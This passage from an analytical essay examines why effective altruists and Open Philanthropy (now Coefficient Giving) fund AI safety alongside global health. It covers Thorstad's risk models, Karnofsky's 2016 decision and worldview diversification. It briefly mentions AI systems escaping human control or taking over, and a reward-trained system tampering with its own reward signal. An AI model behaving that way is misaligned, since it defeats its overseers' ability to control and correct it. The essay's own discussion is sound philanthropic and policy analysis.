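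A government can also justify spending that an effective altruist would reject. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, so a $400 billion programme would cost $80,000 per life. That is far less than the Department of Transportation is willing to spend to save a life, but at least fourteen times what GiveWell's charities need. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which would lower the cost to $16,000, still about three times GiveWell's highest figure. Their argument is a good reason for governments to do more, but it does not show that a donor who cares only about living people should stop funding bednets. The AI part of the programme might be much more cost-effective than the rest, but that again depends on how much risk it removes.

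Shulman and Thornley also warn that the argument from future generations can require too much. If the absence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, a government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. This is a problem for longtermists who think that only outcomes matter, but those who accept side constraints can say there are limits to what a government may force people to sacrifice.

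### Reasons from the past and from virtue

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives several moral reasons for protecting humanity, and only some of them involve adding up wellbeing. *Ethics of existential risk*, a reference entry on an EA forum, lists the book's five "moral foundations": the future, the present, the past, civilizational virtues and cosmic significance. The present matters because a catastrophe could kill billions of people. The past matters because earlier generations left us projects and traditions that would end with us. Cosmic significance matters because humanity may be the only intelligent life in the universe.

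The argument from virtue treats humanity as if it were one person. In a Future of Life Institute interview about *The Precipice* (2020), Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and that ours is about 200,000 years old, which makes humanity an adolescent. He compares its leaders, who rarely plan more than a couple of elections ahead, to a teenager who risks the rest of their life for the next eight hours. We would call such a person imprudent and impatient.

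A conservative who cares about tradition could accept these reasons and reject utilitarianism. But the reasons are hard to weigh against the good that bednets do. Respect for our ancestors is a reason not to let humanity die out, but it doesn't help a donor choose between a one-in-a-million reduction in that risk and saving 200,000 children. Effective altruists want to know how much good each option does, so they usually go back to counting lives.

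### Will the danger pass?

Even people who accept the total view can doubt that reducing existential risk is worth as much as Bostrom thinks. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, considers a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20 per cent per century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as a single century. With a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, it is worth 999 times as much.

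Now suppose that we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later centuries as they were. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If we survive, we get this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. Multiplying the two gives

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk gives us more to prevent now but also means that later dangers will probably kill us soon anyway. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one century. Thorstad says that reducing the risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

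This problem also applies to Bostrom's enormous populations. The supercluster is so large that settling it would take many millions of years, but a species that faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century would have about a one in five billion chance of lasting even ten thousand years.

The best reply is that the danger is temporary. Ord says in the interview that this may be the most dangerous time there will ever be, a view Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad calculates the value of a project that reduces this century's risk by a tenth. In the simple model, it is worth 0.1v. If the 20 per cent risk lasts for only two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent, the project is worth 16v, and if the risk falls to 0.01 per cent, it is worth 160v. These higher values depend on the danger ending soon. If it lasts for twenty centuries, they drop to 0.4v and 3v.

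Thorstad does not think anyone has shown that the risk will fall so far. Ord hopes humanity will grow wiser, but does not explain how that would make us hundreds of times safer. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they already do on cleaning up pollution. Thorstad answers that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction think it comes from new technology, which will keep advancing.

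He leaves aside an important argument, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Bostrom's 2026 paper mentions some ways a superintelligence that shared our goals might do this, such as helping countries avoid war and countering new bioweapons. If so, getting through the arrival of AI safely could secure a very long future, and AI safety would be worth far more than fv. This is plausible, but it is another factual prediction about a technology that nobody has built yet. Someone who doubts it can still accept the case based on people alive today.

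Gains this large also raise the problem of tiny probabilities, which is one of MacAskill's reasons for seeking an alternative to the total view. If a good future would contain 10²³ people, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing it is worth 100 billion lives, more than saving everyone alive today for certain. Effective altruists can reply that a 10 per cent risk from AI is not tiny. But this reply is incomplete, because a single donor's effect on that risk may be.

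### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and LessWrong

Some people were worried about AI before they had heard of effective altruism. Bostrom published a paper called "How Long Before Superintelligence?" in 1998, nine years before GiveWell began. Another early figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill us all and that governments should ban its development worldwide. Anyone who believes this has a selfish reason to worry about AI, even if they reject the total view and don't care about strangers.

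This group's influence is visible in the surveys. Rethink Priorities found that in 2019, the odds of rating AI risk a top priority were 2.5 times as high for LessWrong members as for other respondents, after adjusting for factors such as gender and involvement in EA. LessWrong may have persuaded them, or people already worried about AI may have been more likely to join. The statistical model also explained only a small part of the differences between respondents.

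Ballan also reports that, in the 2024 survey, respondents who endorsed longtermism or were comfortable with long shots tended to give AI a higher priority. But respondents were split over whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, with an average answer close to neutral. Yet about 70 per cent rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, so some of them must have had other reasons for prioritising AI.

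In his essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) argues that effective altruists should now look beyond the danger of AI escaping human control and take on the task of "making the transition to a post-AGI society go well". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. He would keep global health, factory farming and AI safety as causes, and add AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion by AI, the welfare and rights of AI systems, and the governance of space.

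His main reason is that hardly anyone works on these problems. AI safety now has fellowships to train newcomers, and some employers offer starting pay of around $1 million a year, so an extra person may do more good elsewhere. He admits that this argument may seem weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since preventing it would then matter more than anything else. He also accepts that better-than-human AI may not arrive within ten years, and plans to reconsider his focus after five years.

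Some people have told MacAskill that he has switched from EA to AI, but he says he is only doing what EA's principles recommend in a rapidly changing world. He describes AI as a set of predictions that affect almost everything one might care about, including how the world's poorest people will fare. This is a convincing reason to work on making AI benefit the poor, because one need only accept the predictions and care about people alive today. It is a less convincing reason to work on space governance, which few people would put ahead of malaria unless they already gave great weight to people who do not yet exist.

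## Why did Open Philanthropy fund AI safety, and why not only that?

Much of the money behind effective altruism's work on AI has come from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff and relies on Open Philanthropy to find grants. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, started out as a sceptic but went on to make the public case for spending some of the couple's money on AI.

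### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2007, Karnofsky first came across the argument that AI could be dangerous. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, the charity where Yudkowsky worked on the problem, and in 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend it. The institute wanted to design an AI whose goals matched human ones. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at more than 90 per cent if anyone switched on such an AI, however carefully they had checked the design. He thought it would be safer to build "tools" like Google Maps, which works out the best route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

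Some of the institute's supporters told him the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's Mugging, philosophers' name for arguments in which an enormous payoff makes up for a tiny probability. But he already considered existential risk a fairly promising area for donors.

By 2016 Karnofsky was an advocate, and he explains why in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016). He had guessed that so few experts were worried because they had good reasons not to be. After getting to know AI researchers better, he concluded that no academic field was responsible for the question. He had also distrusted projects that didn't offer repeated chances to try something, see what happens and adjust. Reading about the history of philanthropy persuaded him that donors had sometimes achieved a great deal through reasoning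 alone. He had also come to trust effective altruists more, because the causes they were excited about tended to look good when his own staff investigated them.

Karnofsky's beliefs about experts, evidence and whom to listen to changed, but his ethics did not. He had long shared the movement's goal of doing as much good as possible. Tuna gives a similar account in an interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She says that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that no single argument changed her mind about AI. She watched the evidence of progress accumulate and trusted the colleagues who were closest to it.

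### The May 2016 decision

On 6 May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that it would make AI risk a major priority. At first this mostly meant senior staff time, because few grants were ready to make. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky defended the decision with the three criteria Open Philanthropy used for every cause.

The first was importance. Karnofsky was moderately confident that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that it was at least 1 per cent. Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but worried that authoritarians or terrorists would misuse it, or that a powerful system would pursue a goal its designers had specified badly. He did not think a catastrophic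 accident was likely. He still called the cause an outlier in importance, because Open Philanthropy used an "expected-value framework" and was interested in unlikely events with enormous effects.

On neglectedness, he knew of only a few organisations that focused on the risks. The only comparable private funder he knew of, Elon Musk, was busy with OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

His biggest reservation had long been tractability, since work on a distant technology could easily be futile. But if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, current research was more likely to be relevant to it. There were also concrete problems to work on, such as how to keep a reward-trained system from tampering with its own reward signal. Even if the early research proved useless, funding it would train people who could help later.

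Karnofsky and his colleagues had also talked to 25 AI researchers and met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. He admitted that his closest advisers and the EA community might be an echo chamber.

The main text of the announcement mentions neither utilitarianism nor future generations. It assumes that a funder should compare causes by how much good they do and accept a high chance of failure in return for a small chance of great success. A donor who cares only about people alive today could agree with both assumptions. But Karnofsky compared the stakes of AI with those of reforming American policy, not with those of distributing bednets, and he did not estimate how much a given sum would reduce the risk. His case therefore doesn't show that such a donor should prefer AI safety to GiveWell's charities.

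### Ten worldviews

Karnofsky did not want to put all the money into AI or any other single cause. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can be about morality, facts or how to reason under uncertainty. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview the funder finds plausible.

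He illustrates the problem with chickens. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25 per cent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years. Someone who values hens and humans equally should think the campaigns are 10,000 times as good as bednets. If a human counts for as much as 100 hens, they are still 100 times as good, but if hens do not matter at all, the campaigns are worthless. The two causes are about equally good only within a narrow range of values for a hen relative to a human, so a donor who settles on one value and maximizes will almost always fund one cause and drop the other.

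Karnofsky's first argument for spreading the money is that returns diminish. He guessed that in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose that there are ten worldviews and that a fixed sum does one unit of good under each of nine of them and five units under the best. With ten such sums to give away, the totals are:

- Spreading: 5 + (9 × 1) = 14 units.
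- Concentrating on the best: 2 × 5 = 10 units.

Spreading the money does better here even though everybody agrees which worldview is best. But if the best worldview is k times as good as each of the others, spreading the money yields k + 9 and concentrating it yields 2k, so concentrating does better whenever k is more than 9.

A funder can also choose something in between. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good, the ideal split in Karnofsky's example gives about 53 per cent to the best worldview and about 5 per cent to each of the others, for a total of 15.7 units. If the best worldview is 1,000 times as good as the others, it should get more than 99.9 per cent.

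Bostrom's astronomical-waste argument implies a ratio far higher than that. Karnofsky accepts that if one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better, this probably outweighs diminishing returns. He has two ways to resist the conclusion, the first of which is to distrust the calculation. He tends to think that all the plausible worldviews are broadly similar in value once he allows for the chance that his whole way of estimating expected value is wrong. Hidden mistakes can also favour spreading money across worldviews. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which ones. Spreading then yields at least 1,008 units, while concentrating on the apparent favourite yields an average of 208.

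The other reply is to deny that the worldviews share a common scale, in which case it makes no sense to call one nine times, or a trillion times, as good as another. Anyone who takes the astronomical numbers at face value needs this reply, because no ordinary rate of diminishing returns can offset them.

Karnofsky's next argument treats worldviews as if they belonged to people with different values. These people bargain behind a veil of ignorance, before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with vastly more money than the rest will fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. By Karnofsky's figures, the rich person would lose only half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, while the others would gain enormously.

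This idea of fairness is appealing but not utilitarian. Nobody actually made the agreement, and a total utilitarian who already has the money may see no reason to honour it, since giving up half of an astronomical amount of good is still a huge loss. Karnofsky thinks both consequentialists and non-consequentialists should give such considerations some weight.

Karnofsky also has practical reasons for funding several causes. A funder with staff in many fields can quickly move money if it changes its mind, which he calls option value. It can also advise donors who have other priorities and learn from causes where results arrive sooner. These reasons do not apply to someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year, and he does not think such donors should diversify.

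### The 2018 plan

In Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan for dividing its money, Karnofsky explained why worldviews might lack a common scale. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a chicken matters 1 per cent as much as a human and a 50 per cent chance that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5 per cent of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. If you keep the same probabilities but measure in chicken lives, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is astronomical and helping the 1,000 people is better.

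Karnofsky thought a similar problem arose in comparing people alive today with people who might never exist. He found the first method more intuitive, but knew of no clear principle for choosing it. He also thought it would beg the question to use an expected-value calculation to answer someone who objects that such calculations are too speculative.

The chicken example shows that probabilities alone do not supply a scale, but one might still exist. A longtermist could propose the value of saving one living person as the unit, since nearly every worldview cares about that. In these units, the stakes are far larger under the total view than under its rivals. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) rejects this common unit in its current explainer, arguing that moral views disagree about what kinds of things matter as well as how much they matter.

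Under the 2018 plan, at least half of the money would probably go to long-termist work, mainly on reducing catastrophic risks. About 10 per cent would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for policy and for scientific research, and a substantial amount for farm animals. Good Ventures' funders would make the final decision.

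Utilitarian ideas about future people are much more visible here than in the 2016 announcement. Karnofsky's intuitions still leaned against giving great weight to creating additional happy people. But he put the chance that he would change his mind at "easily over 10%", and thought he might then consider preventing extinction at least a trillion times as valuable as a count of the lives saved today would suggest. This possibility was one of his reasons for giving long-termist work the largest share. His other reasons included that few philanthropists were funding it and that AI seemed to make the present an unusually good time to act. He added that if work on catastrophic risks reduced them enough, its benefits to the current generation could also justify it.

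The 10 per cent for straightforward charity came from a different kind of moral thinking. Karnofsky wanted to be ethical by many standards, "not all of which are consequentialist", and would have felt uneasy about giving almost nothing to proven ways of helping the poor. His explanation was partly that costly and obvious generosity gives other people reason to trust a funder's motives. The other board members shared the intuition but mostly not the explanation, though they would probably have agreed that they would worry more about deceiving themselves without such giving. The figure was a judgement call, but he thought less than 1 per cent would clearly be too little and more than 50 per cent too much.

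Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the explainer that has replaced Karnofsky's essay, makes the lack of a common scale its main argument and moves diminishing returns to second place. This order is right for answering the astronomical-waste argument. Coefficient Giving concedes that its philosophical position is controversial and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard", which a committed utilitarian would have to consider a mistake in their own giving.

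### Where the money goes now

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field like this for the next decade or so. The field has grown since then, and Coefficient Giving now says that it is limited more by staff time than by a lack of promising projects.

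Global health is getting a similar amount this year. In July, Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it was raising an earlier commitment of $175 million to $1 billion. It calls the increase a one-off surge, so the similar sums don't establish an even split between moral outlooks. At the earlier figure, AI safety would have received nearly six times as much as GiveWell's recommendations.

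The surge is happening mainly because Coefficient Giving expects other donors to arrive soon. If in a few years those donors will pay for the cheapest ways to save lives, it makes sense to spend more now. Charities also need time to grow before they can use larger sums. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects potentially billions of dollars, but warns that the forecast depends on the price of some extremely volatile assets and that the money may never come.

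A secondary reason to give to poor people now is that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that they will need less help later. The AI programme is also expanding partly because transformative AI now seems closer, so one factual belief has increased spending on both causes.

Moral hedging had little to do with the increase. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, regards GiveWell's grants as a modestly valuable extra form of worldview diversification, while a colleague thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already covers their advantages. That disagreement is about the reasons for spending more of the global health budget this year and sending more of it to GiveWell. But the separate global health budget itself exists because Coefficient Giving hedges between worldviews. That budget has its own standard, which for health programmes is now a year of healthy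 life for every $100. The announcement about AI contains no comparable figure.

Other funders have also supported AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, already supported the Singularity Institute when he debated its ideas with Karnofsky in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's longtermist foundation, made grants in 2022 until FTX collapsed. Shareholders in the AI company Anthropic may become another large source of funding, and are probably among the donors Coefficient Giving expects. 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder is Open Philanthropy, has disclosed that Karnofsky's wife is Anthropic's president. That is a conflict of interest in his recent work on AI, but it cannot explain the 2016 decision, because Anthropic did not yet exist.

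### Should a funder hedge?

Some critics think worldview diversification is unnecessary. They argue that maximizing expected value already leads a large funder to support many causes, because each extra dollar in a field does less good than the last. A funder could therefore estimate how fast returns diminish and divide its money accordingly, as in the 53 per cent split above. The critics add that a funder unsure how much animals matter should pay for more research on the question. Coefficient Giving is also tiny next to the world economy, so it could concentrate on whatever others neglect and leave diversification to society as a whole.

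The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, a co-author of the study guide to Singer's essay, defends diversification in *The train to crazy town* (2026). He thinks it is too risky for people to weigh every theory by its stakes and go "all in" on the best option, because they often cannot find the flaw in a plausible argument. He allows that an ideal reasoner might do well that way. For the rest of us, he would divide resources among imaginary subagents, each acting for one worldview, roughly in proportion to how credible the worldviews are. One subagent might focus on shrimp, another on the distant future, and another on the most reliable ways to help people today. This gives every credible worldview some resources and prevents any subagent from taking them all, however large the numbers in its favour.

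The critics are right that their method is more precise and does more good when worldviews have roughly similar value. But if one worldview is estimated to be a trillion times as good as the rest, the same method gives it practically all the money, and a mistake in that estimate would waste practically all of it. Chappell's argument works even if moral views do share a common scale, so it gives a funder a less controversial reason to hedge than the one Coefficient Giving puts first. However, it doesn't determine exactly how much each worldview should get. Chappell admits that the division is partly arbitrary, and that adjusting it for the stakes might let one worldview dominate the others again.

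Karnofsky had come to distrust maximizing for a related reason. Two months before FTX collapsed, he gave the warning that Ord later echoed in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky 2022), and added that effective altruists were trying to maximize something they could neither define nor measure. Many of them took utilitarianism as their best guess, but he thought it unclear whether utilitarianism favours keeping promises, and whether it favours telling the truth when a lie would raise more money. Even if 80 per cent of utilitarian effective altruists decided it favours honesty, the other 20 per cent could make the community unusually untrustworthy.

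Holden Karnofsky believed that effective altruists mostly avoided the dangers of maximization, but *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* credits their ordinary good sense for this, not the movement's ideas. After FTX collapsed, he said he would write that part less reassuringly. Dividing a budget between worldviews keeps all the money from being spent according to one theory, but it does not stop a donor from stealing or a grantee from lying. Chappell therefore adds a separate rule against breaking ordinary moral norms for the greater good, which he defends with the old utilitarian warning against naive calculation.
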